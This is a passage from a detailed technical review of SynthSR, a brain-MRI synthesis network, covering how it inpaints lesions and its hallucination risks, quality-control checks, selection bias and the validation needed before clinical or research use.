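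New norms would not make an individual patient's score precise. In Hiroshima, the change in severity from the real scan to the synthetic image had a median of +0.62 and limits of −1.09 to +2.32, and about 9% of patients fell outside those limits. A patient with a real score of 1.2, which indicates mild shrinkage, could therefore score anywhere from 0.1 to 3.5 on the synthetic image, a range that includes scores in all four severity categories. Subtracting the median shift would move the range to between −0.5 and 2.9 without narrowing it.

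## What happens to tumours, strokes and other lesions?

SynthSR removes lesions by design. In one of the patients whom the Hiroshima team excluded, it had filled in a stroke with normal-looking tissue.

### Why remove lesions at all?

Programs such as FreeSurfer rely on each structure having roughly its usual shape, position and brightness. A large stroke or tumour can change all of these, and the program may stop early or draw wrong borders. In *FastSurfer-LIT*, Pollak, Kügler and colleagues (2025) ran FreeSurfer on the scans of 15 patients with tumours, surgical cavities or other damage. It failed to produce complete results within 24 hours for four of them. When SynthSR processed the scans first, FreeSurfer failed for only one.

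Leaving such patients out can bias a study. Suppose researchers want to know how strokes affect memory, but the software fails mainly on the largest strokes. The remaining patients have smaller strokes and probably better memories, so the study will underestimate the harm.

Successful inpainting replaces the lesion with normal-looking tissue and leaves the rest of the brain unchanged. If inpainting is incomplete, part of the lesion remains, perhaps in an altered form, like the small lesions that were distorted in the Erlangen study. The term "hallucination" is more useful when reserved for anatomy that is wrong even as a replacement, such as grey matter inside a ventricle, and for invented structures outside the lesion. Strictly, it also covers successful inpainting, because the patient does not have the tissue shown in the image.

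### Aligning scans before and after tumour treatment

Iglesias and colleagues tested SynthSR on BraTS-Reg, a public set of hospital scans from 140 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Each patient was scanned before surgery and again at follow-up. Researchers align such pairs to look for early signs of where a tumour will spread or return. Experts had marked the same landmarks on both scans, so the distance between matching landmarks after alignment measures the error.

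The team used NiftyReg, a program that bends one image until it matches another. When a tumour in one original scan had no counterpart in the other, NiftyReg tried to match borders that did not correspond, which badly distorted the surrounding tissue. On the synthetic images, both areas looked like ordinary brain and the deformation was smoother. The average landmark error fell by 10 to 20% for all four contrasts and at all three settings for how finely the program could bend the image. On the plain T1-weighted scans, however, the errors varied more between landmarks with SynthSR than without it.

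These results come from 1,075 of the 1,252 landmarks. The team rejected the other 177 in a quality check and published a list of those they kept.

Inpainting suits alignment well because the new tissue only has to keep the tumour from causing alignment errors, and does not have to be correct. The team could then apply the deformation to the original scan, where the tumour is still visible. They used the synthetic images in a similar way to align the scans of 1,251 glioma patients and map where tumours occur most often. Neither experiment tested whether volumes measured on the filled images are accurate.

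### What does a volume mean after a stroke?

The stroke test did measure volumes, using ATLAS, a public collection of 655 T1-weighted scans with hand-drawn stroke outlines. The team ran SynthSR and then FreeSurfer, and compared the volumes of deep structures on the side of the stroke with those on the other side. The comparison included 598 scans in which more than two-thirds of the damage was in one hemisphere. The last column of the table shows how the volume on the stroke side correlated with the size of the stroke.

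| Structure | Other side (mm³) | Stroke side (mm³) | Difference | Correlation with stroke size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 4,861 | 4,831 | −0.6% | 0.00 |
| Amygdala | 2,113 | 1,999 | −5.4% | −0.30 |
| Thalamus | 7,131 | 5,958 | −16.4% | −0.41 |
| Putamen | 5,442 | 4,642 | −14.7% | −0.49 |
| Caudate | 4,551 | 4,096 | −10.0% | −0.35 |

On the other side of the brain, no structure's volume correlated significantly with stroke size. Iglesias and colleagues point out that earlier studies also found strong asymmetry in the thalamus and none in the hippocampus. The synthetic images still contain information about the stroke, and SynthSR evidently does not just make the two sides equal.

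It is less clear what the 5,958 cubic millimetres of thalamus represent. Suppose a stroke destroys 1,000 cubic millimetres of a 7,000 cubic millimetre thalamus. One researcher may want the volume of the surviving tissue (6,000), and another the volume before the stroke (7,000). FreeSurfer will measure about 7,000 if SynthSR fills the gap with thalamus, about 6,000 if it fills the gap with white matter, and something in between if it uses a mixture. The surviving tissue may also have shrunk since the stroke, which is often what researchers want to study. The measured volume combines these effects, and researchers cannot use the synthetic image to separate them.

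The differences could still result from how SynthSR fills in lesions, even though they agree with published asymmetries. The average stroke in ATLAS was centred in the deep white matter and the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei that includes the putamen and caudate. The structures with the largest differences were therefore in or near the area where SynthSR had the most to fill in. If it tended to replace damaged thalamus with white matter, the thalamus would measure smaller on the stroke side even if the surviving tissue had not shrunk. This error would increase with stroke size, which would also produce the negative correlations.

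Published studies give only the direction and rough size of an average difference, and quite different errors can produce the same average. A reference measurement gives the correct answer for each brain. It could come from a scan taken before the stroke, or from a healthy person's scan with a simulated lesion added.

Researchers could avoid some of the ambiguity by excluding the filled area from the measurement, but SynthSR does not record where that area is. On the FreeSurfer mailing list, Eugenio, the tool's main developer, confirmed to a user, AJ, that SynthSR works with multiple sclerosis lesions, but said it could not save their outlines or volume. Anyone who needs these has to get them from the original scan.

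### Failures that the developers show

The developers' paper gives examples of two kinds of failure. One is incomplete inpainting, which occurred in some patients with infiltrating tumours. These tumours spread gradually into healthy tissue, and SynthSR did not fully remove the resulting gradient in brightness because it was trained on simulated lesions with definite edges. Measuring software has to label the remaining gradient as some kind of normal tissue, so its volume measurements for the surrounding tissue may be wrong.

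The other example is a large stroke, which SynthSR filled with white matter and cortex. But it drew an unnaturally smooth white matter boundary and put grey matter inside the neighbouring inferior lateral ventricle. This ventricle runs alongside the hippocampus and holds less than 1 mL in a typical healthy adult, so even 0.2 mL of invented tissue would be a large error. The paper does not report how often either failure occurs.

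*Unraveling Normal Anatomy via Fluid-Driven Anomaly Randomization* (Liu, Lawry Aguila and Iglesias, 2025) later measured the problem in simulated cases. It introduced UNA, another network that reconstructs healthy anatomy from damaged brains. The team added simulated lesions to 1,000 healthy scans, so they knew what the tissue underneath looked like. Inside the lesions, SynthSR's average brightness error was about two to five times UNA's, depending on the type of scan. The comparison favoured UNA, which had trained on other scans from the same collections, and SynthSR's standard contrast also raised its measured error. But the team saw other failures that contrast cannot explain. On one noisy CT scan, SynthSR failed to reproduce the anatomy at all. On real stroke scans, the older networks tended to create unrealistic patterns in and around the damage. This criticism comes partly from Iglesias,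 who led the development of SynthSR.

UNA also receives a mirrored copy of the scan, so it can use the healthy side of the brain as a guide to the damaged side. This should make the replacement tissue more specific to the patient, but it could also hide the asymmetry that stroke researchers want to measure. When a lesion completely covered the anatomy, UNA sometimes "over-corrected" it.

### Do direct losses prevent hallucination?

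Iglesias and colleagues left out an adversarial loss because they consider it much more likely to cause hallucination than direct losses, which compare each prediction with a known answer.

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) explained in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* how methods such as adversarial training, which make outputs resemble a whole collection of images, can add or remove disease. Suppose a network learns to turn FLAIR scans into T1-weighted ones. Half the FLAIR scans in its training set show tumours, but none of the T1-weighted scans do. An output with a tumour is then easy to recognise as artificial, so training rewards the network for removing tumours. If only the T1-weighted scans showed tumours, training would reward adding them to healthy brains. Cohen and colleagues recommended that doctors not interpret such images directly.

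Training on matched pairs of images reduces the problem, because each output can then be compared with its own correct image. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks*, a 2021 review of cancer imaging, discusses a comparison in which pix2pix, a paired method, was more stable than an unpaired one but probably still hallucinated. Pix2pix combines direct and adversarial losses, so the comparison does not show how a network trained only with direct losses would behave. The review suggests adding a loss that checks specific areas, such as a tumour that an expert has outlined.

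The developers' argument is convincing for invented detail, because a direct loss penalises a realistic fold in the wrong place, while an adversarial loss may reward it. But direct losses do not protect real lesions. SynthSR's target images contain no lesions, so its direct losses reward removing tumours, as the adversarial loss does in the example above, though SynthSR's developers intended this effect.

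A direct loss also cannot help where a large stroke has left no trace of the original folds. The L1 loss then favours a cautious guess, which may explain the smooth boundary in the developers' stroke example. The developers suggest that an adversarial loss or an uncertainty estimate might help here. An adversarial loss would probably make errors in the new tissue harder for users to recognise, without making the tissue more accurate.

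Newer studies suggest that losing real lesions can be a bigger problem than adding false ones. Khodakarami, Li and colleagues (2026, *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?*) used sharp FLAIR scans of 29 older people, on which an expert had outlined 2,597 lesions. They simulated thick slices, restored the scans with several methods and ran a lesion-detection program on the results. The best method was ECLARE, a successor to SMORE. With it, the program missed 24% of the lesions it had found on the sharp scans when slices were 3 mm thick, and 38% when they were 5 mm thick. Most of the missed lesions were small, and false lesions were rare at every size.

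Most of these losses occurred because the thick slices had already blurred the lesions before ECLARE processed them. The program found more lesions after any of the restoration methods than on the unrestored thick slices. Another method used a sharp T1-weighted scan as a guide but did no better overall than interpolation, probably because many small lesions are hard to see on T1-weighted scans. This method also made the total lesion volume 54% larger than in the expert's outlines at 5 mm, mostly by enlarging real lesions, so counting invented lesions would miss much of the error.

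A network's training data also matter. *Pathology Randomization for Synthetic Priors and Zero-Shot Detection* (2026) tested super-resolution with a generative model trained only on healthy brains, aiming to sharpen the scans while keeping the lesions. The result was less accurate than plain interpolation in all but one of 1,183 completed cases. Inside the lesions, the average deficit was 4.0 to 7.2 decibels, depending on the dataset; 7 decibels corresponds to about five times the mean squared error. In every dataset, the deficit was larger inside the lesions than across the whole brain, as one would expect if the model made diseased tissue look healthier.

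Neither study tested SynthSR, but they show that a low risk of invented lesions is little reassurance when the main danger is that real lesions disappear.

### A normal-looking image does not mean a normal brain

If SynthSR inpaints lesions as intended, a patient with a brain tumour can have a synthetic T1 that looks like a healthy person's. **A normal-looking synthetic image is therefore no evidence that the brain is normal.** Normal-looking white matter could mean that the patient has no lesion there, that SynthSR removed one, or that the original slices were too thick to show one.

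Iglesias and colleagues state that SynthSR is not meant to produce images for clinical diagnosis, and FreeSurfer's page on the tool mentions the inpainting. But a doctor who opens the image in a hospital archive may have read neither, and could miss a lesion. Researchers could also miss unexpected disease in participants if they look only at the synthetic images, so they need to check the original scans.

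A strange fold or an unusually small ventricle on a synthetic image may be an error in the filling rather than real anatomy, so it also needs checking against the original scan.

### Filling only the marked lesion

FastSurfer-LIT takes a T1-weighted scan and a mask that marks the voxels to replace. It fills the masked area with random noise, then removes the noise in many small steps using diffusion models, which are networks trained to turn noise into realistic images. The surrounding scan guides the result. The program alternates between three of these networks, one for each slice direction, so that the new tissue fits in all three dimensions. It does not use the lesion's own brightness and leaves every voxel outside the mask unchanged.

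SynthSR needs no mask, which saves work, but it can change any part of the image. Pollak and colleagues compared the two tools on healthy people's scans with simulated lesions. One set had glioblastomas, an aggressive type of glioma, and simulated how a growing tumour pushes tissue aside. The other had multiple sclerosis lesions. The reference was FreeSurfer's labelling of the same scans without lesions, deformed to match the simulated tumours where necessary. The table shows the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two outlines are, ignoring the largest 5% of distances. Virtual Brain Grafting is an older tool that copies tissue from a healthy donor brain.

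| Method before FreeSurfer | Simulated glioblastoma | Simulated multiple sclerosis |
|---|---|---|
| No filling | 3.27 mm | 1.25 mm |
| SynthSR | 4.47 mm | 3.02 mm |
| Virtual Brain Grafting | 1.42 mm | 1.28 mm |
| FastSurfer-LIT | 1.33 mm | 1.14 mm |

With SynthSR, the outlines were less accurate than with no filling. Multiple sclerosis lesions did little harm to FreeSurfer's outlines, which suggests that most of SynthSR's error came from changes to the rest of the brain. The test also put SynthSR at a disadvantage. The scans were already sharp and T1-weighted, so there was nothing to gain from super-resolution or a change of contrast, and the reference came from the original images. FastSurfer-LIT's developers ran the comparison. Even so, the result is a good reason not to use SynthSR just to remove lesions from a research-quality scan.

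FreeSurfer had the fewest surface defects to repair, such as holes and false bridges in the cortex, when it used SynthSR's images, so a surface with few defects can still be in the wrong place. Synthetic images also do not work with every program. FastSurfer failed on four of the 15 patients' scans after SynthSR processed them, but on none of the originals.

After segmentation, FastSurfer-LIT labels the filled area as lesion again, so researchers can leave it out of their volume measurements. The result still depends on the mask. If the mask misses part of a surgical cavity, the program may extend the cavity into the area it is filling, so its developers recommend making the mask slightly too large.

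In a separate test on patients' scans, an expert who did not know which tool had produced each result preferred FastSurfer-LIT to Virtual Brain Grafting in 79 of the 86 comparisons with a clear winner. The expert did not rate SynthSR.

*MSRepaint* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar diffusion model for multiple sclerosis. The model also changes only the marked voxels, and it took about 3 minutes per scan, compared with 60 for FastSurfer-LIT. The two were about equally accurate, but the tests were small: one simulated brain, 15 patients, and scans of 10 healthy people with lesions added. In the 15 patients, MSRepaint was not significantly better than two older programs that fill lesions by simpler rules, so the choice of tool may matter little for small lesions. The team did not test SynthSR. With a different setting, MSRepaint can also add realistic lesions to scans of healthy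 brains.

### Keeping the lesions

Both mask-based tools start from a T1-weighted scan, and the tests of FastSurfer-LIT used isotropic scans with voxels of 1 mm or less. A hospital FLAIR scan with 5 mm slices needs conversion first, and SynthSR would remove the lesion. SuperSynth makes a synthetic T1 without inpainting, so in principle a user could convert the scan with it and then fill the marked lesion with FastSurfer-LIT. No published study appears to have tested this combination.

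SuperSynth also labels white matter lesions, but not tumours or strokes. Iglesias says its lesion labelling is similar to that of WMH-SynthSeg. When Khodakarami and colleagues tested WMH-SynthSeg, it found every lesion wider than 10 mm but only 12% of those under 3 mm, even on the sharp scans. A lesion can therefore be visible in SuperSynth's image but missing from its label map.

### Using SynthSR to find lesions

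The simplest way to find any lesions SynthSR has removed is to compute the difference between its output and the original scan. Liu and colleagues tried this on the ATLAS stroke scans, and the resulting maps had a Dice overlap of only 0.24 with the hand-drawn outlines, compared with 0.31 for UNA. SynthSR changes contrast and fine detail throughout the brain, so many of the differences are unrelated to the stroke.

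Freeman, Atalay and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Lesion Expansion in Chronic Traumatic Brain Injury*, compared labels instead of brightness. They studied 24 people with lasting damage to the cortex from a head injury. Each had two 1 mm T1-weighted scans, usually about three years apart. The team ran FreeSurfer on each original scan and on its SynthSR version, and marked a voxel as lesion if its label changed in one of these ways:

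- from white matter to grey matter
- from fluid to grey matter, white matter or background
- from abnormally dark white matter to normal white matter

The program then removed small false detections, and trained raters corrected the rest by hand. This took 10 to 20 minutes per scan, compared with 60 to 90 minutes for drawing the lesions from scratch.

The manual step is essential. SynthSR enlarged grey matter and shrank white matter even in the healthy Erlangen volunteers, so some healthy voxels probably change from white to grey too. Everyone in Freeman's study had visible lesions on both scans, so the results don't measure how often the method would find lesions in people who have none. Freeman's team also chose the rules by looking at some of the same scans.

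The corrected lesion volumes correlated with volumes from a neurologist's manual outlines at 0.95 at the first visit and 0.94 at the second. But the lesions ranged from about 2.5 to 104 mL, and such a wide range tends to raise the correlation. The average error was 5.7 mL at the first visit and 9.0 mL at the second, while the median lesion had grown by only 3.2 mL. Freeman and colleagues found no significant difference between the corrected and manual volumes, but with errors this large, that does not make them interchangeable.

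The study's main finding was that lesions kept growing more than a year after the injury. This finding does not depend on SynthSR's accuracy, because the team measured the growth on the neurologist's outlines. Their method is useful for giving raters a first draft, but when three raters corrected the same drafts for ten scans, their final outlines had an average Dice overlap of only 0.66.

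## How can a failed or misleading output be caught?

SynthSR produces an image from almost any scan, so users cannot rely on a missing file or an error message to reveal a problem. Iglesias and colleagues list no quality score among the options on the tool's page. Users have to judge the result from the original scan, the synthetic T1 and the measurements.

### Why bad outputs look good

SynthSR was trained to produce clean images even from poor scans, so a synthetic T1 has crisp borders and even brightness even when the original barely showed the anatomy. It therefore lacks most of the blur and streaks that a radiologist can use to recognise an uncertain border on a real scan.

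Other enhancement networks have the same problem. *Enhancing Ultra-low-field MRI with Segmentation-guided Adversarial Learning* (2026) shows a portable scan with no signal around the nose, and several methods generated features there anyway. Errors around the nose are easy to spot and do not affect brain volumes, but tissue invented to fill a signal gap inside the brain would be much harder to recognise without the original scan for comparison.

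### What a hospital archive contains

Bottani, Burgos and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic quality control of brain T1-weighted magnetic resonance images*, checked 5,500 images from hospitals in Greater Paris. The file labels suggested that all were 3D T1-weighted brain scans, and the team had already dropped those with fewer than 40 slices, but 26% were not T1-weighted scans of a whole brain. Some of these were cut off, and others showed only tissue that a program had already segmented. Another 30% were of bad quality, 28% medium and 16% good.

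These percentages are not failure rates for SynthSR. Most of the bad images had poor contrast between grey and white matter, which SynthSR can sometimes handle. The study also left out thick-slice scans, which are the main reason for using SynthSR. Bottani and colleagues trained a network to sort the images automatically. Its balanced accuracy was above 90% for finding unsuitable images and above 80% for finding bad ones, but a hospital would have to retest it on other types of scan.

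Movement often reduces contrast as well as sharpness. In the Paris archive, grey and white matter were also hard to distinguish throughout the brain in 73% of the images with severe movement. SynthSR will still draw a border between the two tissues in such images.

Some scans cover only part of the head. In their large hospital test, Iglesias and colleagues left out scans with an intracranial volume below 1.1 litres, which usually meant partial coverage. This rule is easy to automate, but a scan of a large head with the top cut off could pass. *Exploring the spatial covariance of cerebral vascular density and amyloid burden* ran SynthSR before FreeSurfer and excluded 11 scans from other hospitals after a visual check because their slices did not cover enough of the brain.

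Archives also contain localisers, which are quick scans of a few slices for planning the examination, and angiograms, which show blood vessels and often suppress the signal from brain tissue. No published study appears to have measured how SynthSR handles either. Filtering by slice count removes most localisers. Angiograms can have many slices, so somebody needs to look at the images as well as their names. The names are unreliable because radiographers type many of them by hand. In Paris, a neuroradiologist had to pick out 3,736 label values that might refer to a 3D T1-weighted scan.

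An error in the file's header, which stores the voxel size, can be harder to notice. If a scan has slices 6 mm apart but the header gives 5 mm, the program will squash the head in that direction, and every volume will be about 17% too small. The synthetic T1 may still look like a normal, slightly flat head. By contrast, an image that seems shifted relative to the original may be fine, because some viewers misread files with different resolutions. The developers recommend checking in Freeview, FreeSurfer's viewer.

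Contrast agent is a more common problem. Doctors inject gadolinium to make blood vessels and some lesions brighter on T1-weighted scans. About 60% of the Paris images that showed a whole brain came from patients who had received it. *The effect of gadolinium-based contrast-agents on automated brain atrophy measurements by FreeSurfer* compared scans of 22 people with multiple sclerosis before and after an injection, during the same visit. FreeSurfer's grey matter volumes and cortical thickness were 3.1 to 17.4% higher afterwards, although the ICCs were all above 0.92. The study used real T1-weighted scans rather than SynthSR's output, and SynthSR might reduce or increase the shift. Until somebody tests this, researchers should use the pre-injection scan if the archive has one, and should not compare patients who received contrast agent with controls who did not.

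### White blocks in clean scans

Checking the input does not catch every failure. In January 2026, Tejendra Singh told the FreeSurfer mailing list that SynthSR had worked on most scans in a dataset with many protocols, but had put white rectangular blocks over the brain in a small subset. The original scans in that subset were T1-weighted with 1 mm isotropic voxels and looked normal. The blocks were in the saved files and appeared in several viewers. Singh had tried the low-field option and planned to repeat the run on another computer, but nobody in the thread identified a cause.

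The case shows that a good input can produce a bad output, but it gives no failure rate because Singh reported neither the number of affected scans nor the total. Anyone who opened these images would have noticed the blocks, but an unattended program processing thousands of files might have added the wrong volumes to a table.

Singh asked whether it was acceptable to use the original scan when SynthSR failed. The original may be the better choice for a single measurement, but using it in a study would mix real and synthetic volumes, which differ systematically. It would be safer to analyse all the T1-weighted scans without SynthSR, or to leave out the affected people and report how many there were.

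### Predicting the Dice overlap

SynthSeg's robust version includes a network that checks each segmentation by predicting the Dice score that each of ten regions would get against a correct outline. To train this network, Billot and colleagues degraded real scans that had reference labels, segmented them and calculated the true scores. The network learned to predict these scores from the segmentations alone. A predicted score below 0.65 in any region counts as a failure.

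The team tested the check on 594 hospital scans, including 94 that were almost unusable, for example because they showed the wrong organ or too little of the brain. An expert on the team judged each segmentation by eye and rejected 18.2%. The table shows approximate counts calculated from the published rates.

| Expert's judgement | Passed by the score | Rejected by the score |
|---|---|---|
| Good (486) | 485 | 1 |
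| Failed (108) | 10 | 98 |

The paper reports a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.906. These figures are consistent with its overall accuracy of 98.1% only if specificity means the share of failures caught, so the check missed about one failure in ten. About 2% of the segmentations that passed were bad.

The 94 unusable scans probably made the test easier. Among the remaining scans, the expert rejected only 4.9% of segmentations, or about 25. If most of the ten missed failures were among those 25, the score would be much less reliable for ordinary scans than it was overall.

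SynthSeg's --qc option saves the scores. *AI segmentation requires accounting for brain size to maintain performance*, a study of infants and children, follows the developers' advice to summarise each scan by its lowest score, so that good scores elsewhere do not hide one bad region. The study lists eight scores, including one for the hippocampus and amygdala together. This combined score could partly hide a poorly outlined amygdala if the hippocampus, which is about twice as large, is outlined well.

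SuperSynth also predicts Dice scores. Iglesias refers users to the SynthSeg paper for the method, but that paper's accuracy figures come from a different segmentation network and may not apply to SuperSynth.

### What a good score can hide

The scoring network receives the label map but not the scan. If SynthSR generates a plausible but false hippocampus and SynthSeg outlines it cleanly, the label map will look normal and the score can be high. A score calculated from the synthetic T1 therefore mainly tests whether SynthSeg could label that image, not whether the image matches the patient's anatomy.

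The cut-off is also too lenient to guarantee an accurate volume. Suppose an outline contains the whole hippocampus but is twice as large. With a true volume of 1 unit, the Dice overlap is

2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67,

which is above 0.65. Even a perfect prediction of the Dice overlap would let this segmentation pass. The check is useful for removing gross failures, but only a comparison with reference scans can show whether the remaining volumes are accurate enough.

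A second measurement can reveal some errors that the score misses. Users can run SynthSeg on the original scan and compare its volumes with those from the synthetic T1. When a patient has several scans, they can also compare the volumes from each before taking the median. If three scans give hippocampal volumes of 6.9, 7.0 and 5.1 mL, the user should inspect the third scan. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because related networks can make the same mistake.

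*A protocol for a cohort study investigating clinical and radiological features* describes several such checks planned for memory clinics in South London. The researchers will look at every SynthSeg output, use the program's built-in score, outline the ventricles by hand on some patients' scans, and compare SynthSeg's labels with those from another program.

Visual checks can be quick. In *Scalable quality control on processing of large diffusion-weighted and structural magnetic resonance*, a rater reviewed about 1,560 T1-weighted scans in under 11 minutes, or roughly 0.4 seconds per scan. At that speed, a person could catch white blocks or a missing half of the brain, but not a border 1 mm out of place.

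### Do uncertainty estimates help?

An uncertainty map would show where a synthetic image is least reliable. One way to make one is to have a network generate several possible images from the same scan and measure how much they differ at each voxel. *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning for Safer Neuroimage Enhancement* (2019) did this with 200 versions of each diffusion MRI scan and used the variation to classify voxels as "safe" or "risky". SynthSR produces a single image without an uncertainty map, and running it again on the same scan gives no new information.

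In *ReDiff*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty could identify failures in images that a diffusion model had made from 64-millitesla scans. They sorted the slices into fifths by uncertainty and counted those with a very low PSNR, about a tenth of the total, as failures. The failure rate was 4.2% in the least uncertain fifth and 24.7% in the most uncertain. Checking only the most uncertain fifth would find 49% of the failures, and checking the two most uncertain fifths would find 71%. Uncertainty is therefore a good way to decide which images to inspect first, but checking only those images would miss many failures. Because the test defined failure by PSNR, it does not show how many wrong volumes the method would catch.

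Uncertainty estimates can also miss invented detail, because a network can invent the same detail every time. In *You Cannot Recover What Was Never Measured*, Khole, Handa and colleagues (2026) tested for invented detail by comparing each enhanced image with a 3-tesla scan of the same person and one of a stranger. If the fine detail matches the stranger's scan equally well, it contains no measurable information about the patient. The fine detail from diffusion models failed this test in all four people. The models' uncertainty maps correlated at 0.39 with the fine-detail errors measured against the person's own scan, and at 0.31 with those measured against the stranger's. The maps therefore mostly marked places that are difficult in any brain, not places where the model had invented something.

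The team also tested SynthSR, but the input scans of only two of the four people passed all the checks. In one person, SynthSR's image stopped matching that person better than the stranger at a pattern width (one bright band plus one dark band) of 12 mm, compared with 5 mm for the untreated portable scan. In the other, both images reached this point at 6 mm. SynthSR did not recover finer personal detail than the portable scan in either person, and it lost some in one. Two people are too few to generalise from. Khole and colleagues do not dispute SynthSR's use for morphometry, which depends on coarser structure.

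This comparison needs a high-quality scan of the same person, so it can help validate a tool but cannot check each new patient's output. The method in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) has the same limit, because it compares a restored image, patch by patch, with its reference. According to the paper, such methods target false structures relevant to a particular task and do not find every error.

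### When the sickest patients drop out

Removing failed scans can bias a study, as leaving out the largest strokes would. Suppose a study has 50 patients with mild disease, whose hippocampi average 6.6 mL, and 50 with severe disease, whose hippocampi average 5.8 mL. The overall average is 6.2 mL, which is 1.0 mL below the controls' 7.2 mL. If 10% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe cases fail, 45 mild and 30 severe cases remain. Their average is

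(45 × 6.6 + 30 × 5.8) / 75 = 6.28 mL,

so the measured difference falls to 0.92 mL even though every remaining volume is correct. A larger study would have the same bias. The Hiroshima exclusions for movement and severe shrinkage could have had this kind of effect.

Researchers can correct for some of this by giving more weight to the kinds of patients who often drop out. In the example, they would count each remaining severe case as 50/30 of a person and each mild case as 50/45, which restores the average of 6.2 mL. This works only if, among equally ill patients, failure is unrelated to hippocampal volume. *Accounting for motion in resting-state fMRI* proposes a more elaborate correction for studies of autism, in which children with usable scans can differ in symptom severity from those without. That correction also starts with an estimate of how likely each child's scan is to be usable.

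Automatic checks can add to the bias by treating signs of disease as faults in the scan. In the study with the fast rater, a program called MRIQC rejected five scans. The rater had accepted four of them, all with features typical of ageing, such as large ventricles. Four scans are too few to establish an error rate, but they show why scans of unusual brains need a second check. In a memory clinic described in *From Big Data to the Clinic*, automatic checks flagged 31 of 212 T1-weighted scans, but after visual inspection the team excluded only three of the 212 entirely. Excluding every flagged scan would have removed about ten times as many patients from the study.

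For *Cross-disorder comparison of brain structures among 4836 individuals with mental disorders*, Cerri, Nersesjan and colleagues (2026) ran recon-all-clinical on 80,624 scans from Danish hospitals, too many for a detailed visual check. They instead removed scans with low predicted Dice scores or extreme measurements. They set the limits for the whole population, not for each diagnosis, to avoid selectively removing the effects of illness. This helps, but a shared limit can still remove a larger share of patients than controls. For example, a limit on ventricle volume three standard deviations above the controls' average would remove about 0.1% of controls. If the patients' average were one standard deviation higher, with the same spread, the limit would remove 2.3% of patients.

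Some failures leave no measurement to check. When SuperSynth cannot process a scan in a batch, it prints a message and moves on to the next one. Researchers should therefore compare the list of input files with the list of outputs, and report the number of missing and rejected scans for each diagnosis and scanner.

### How to test a tool at one hospital

A hospital that has pairs of routine and high-resolution T1-weighted scans can estimate its own errors with a test like the one that Singer and colleagues ran in Erlangen. It could follow these steps:

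1. Choose pairs from every scanner and protocol that the hospital plans to use. Include patients with severe disease and imperfect scans, and count each person only once.
2. Fix the whole procedure before looking at the results. Record the versions of SynthSR and the measuring software, the options used and the rules for excluding scans. Changing an option such as --v1 or --lowfield means starting the test again.
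3. Set the largest acceptable error in advance, based on the intended use. A group study might limit how much the bias can differ between patients and controls. For individual patients, the limits of agreement have to be narrower than any change that would affect a decision.
4. Run every scan and count the failures before removing any. If none of 50 scans fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.
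5. Plot each difference between the synthetic and real volumes against their average. Calculate the bias and limits of agreement, and look for differences by protocol, diagnosis and brain size.
6. Repeat the test after a change of scanner, scan settings or software. Even SynthSeg's volumes changed with the type of T1-weighted scan in *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques for harmonizing brain volume measurements*.

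The number of pairs determines how precisely the test can measure the errors. The standard error of each limit of agreement is approximately

standard deviation of the differences × √(3 / number of pairs).

With 50 pairs and the 27 mL scatter for total brain volume in the Erlangen patients, the standard error of each limit of agreement is 27 × √(3/50), or about 6.6 mL. Each limit therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about ±13 mL. Halving that uncertainty would take 200 pairs.

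Suppose the hospital decides that, after correction for the average bias, 95% of errors must be within 60 mL. If 50 pairs show a scatter of 27 mL, the estimated limits are ±53 mL, but the true limits could be as wide as ±66 mL. The hospital would need about 170 pairs to be reasonably confident of meeting its standard. If protocols differ in bias or scatter, it would need enough pairs for each protocol.

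## Can the images be used to diagnose or treat patients?

Iglesias and colleagues, who developed SynthSR, emphasise that it is meant to produce scans that measuring software can process, not images for diagnosis. The tool inpaints abnormalities, so a radiologist could miss a tumour that it had removed. The developers do expect doctors to use it to measure brain structures on ordinary hospital scans, for instance to follow a patient over time. This use is a more open question, and other groups have suggested specific clinical applications for the measurements.

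### The clinical uses that others propose

*SynthSR-generated 3D T1-weighted MRI from routine 2D clinical images* proposes SynthSR as a practical alternative for dementia scoring when a patient cannot manage a 3D scan. Each conversion took only 77 seconds on a laptop, but the scores shifted so much that a clinic would first have to choose and test a new cut-off.

The diagnoses in that test should come from specialists who have not seen the MRI scan. In Hiroshima, the specialists used brain imaging along with clinical and psychological information. Visible shrinkage may therefore have influenced the diagnoses that the shrinkage score was tested against, which would make both types of scan look more accurate than they are. The test also needs a realistic comparison, which for a patient who cannot lie still is a doctor's judgement of the original 2D scan rather than a perfect 3D scan.

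Singer and colleagues' proposal concerns anti-amyloid drugs, which clear a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. According to Sorby-Adams (2024), these drugs have made it more important to identify patients who may benefit and to monitor them for disease progression and side effects. To show that synthetic images can track progression, researchers would have to take a real 3D scan and a routine scan of the same people at each of two or more visits, then compare the measured changes.

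Doctors still need the original scans to monitor side effects, however accurate the synthetic volumes are. The main side effects visible on MRI are swelling and small bleeds, which doctors look for on FLAIR and blood-sensitive scans. A T1-weighted image shows both poorly, and SynthSR might also fill in the affected tissue.

A third possible use is automated diagnosis, in which a program converts a scan into disease probabilities. Riedel and colleagues found that synthetic images distorted these probabilities, so they advised caution and recommended starting from a 3D scan where possible. They also found that FreeSurfer's recon-all failed on some of their synthetic images. A diagnostic program would need to be tested on synthetic images made from the same types of scan that the clinic uses, because it may be less accurate on synthetic images than on real scans.

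### A reader study with Nigerian patients

In the tests of SynthSR in Boston, Erlangen, Munich and Hiroshima, radiologists were not asked to diagnose patients from the images. Neuroradiologists did judge enhanced images in a 2026 study by Muhammad and a team based mainly in London, but those images came from a different tool, MS-HVED.

Hospitals often scan a patient in two or three orientations, each with thick slices. MS-HVED combines whichever of these scans are available into one image with 1 mm voxels, which can recover anatomy that a single scan leaves out. For example, an axial scan may stop just below a tumour near the top of the head, while the sagittal scan includes it. SynthSR processes one scan at a time, so it could not show that tumour from the axial scan even if it preserved lesions.

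MS-HVED first processes each scan separately. At every location, it calculates a set of internal features and a variance for each feature, which indicates how uncertain it is. It then combines the scans with a weighted average:

combined value = Σ(m × T × μ) / (1 + Σ(m × T))

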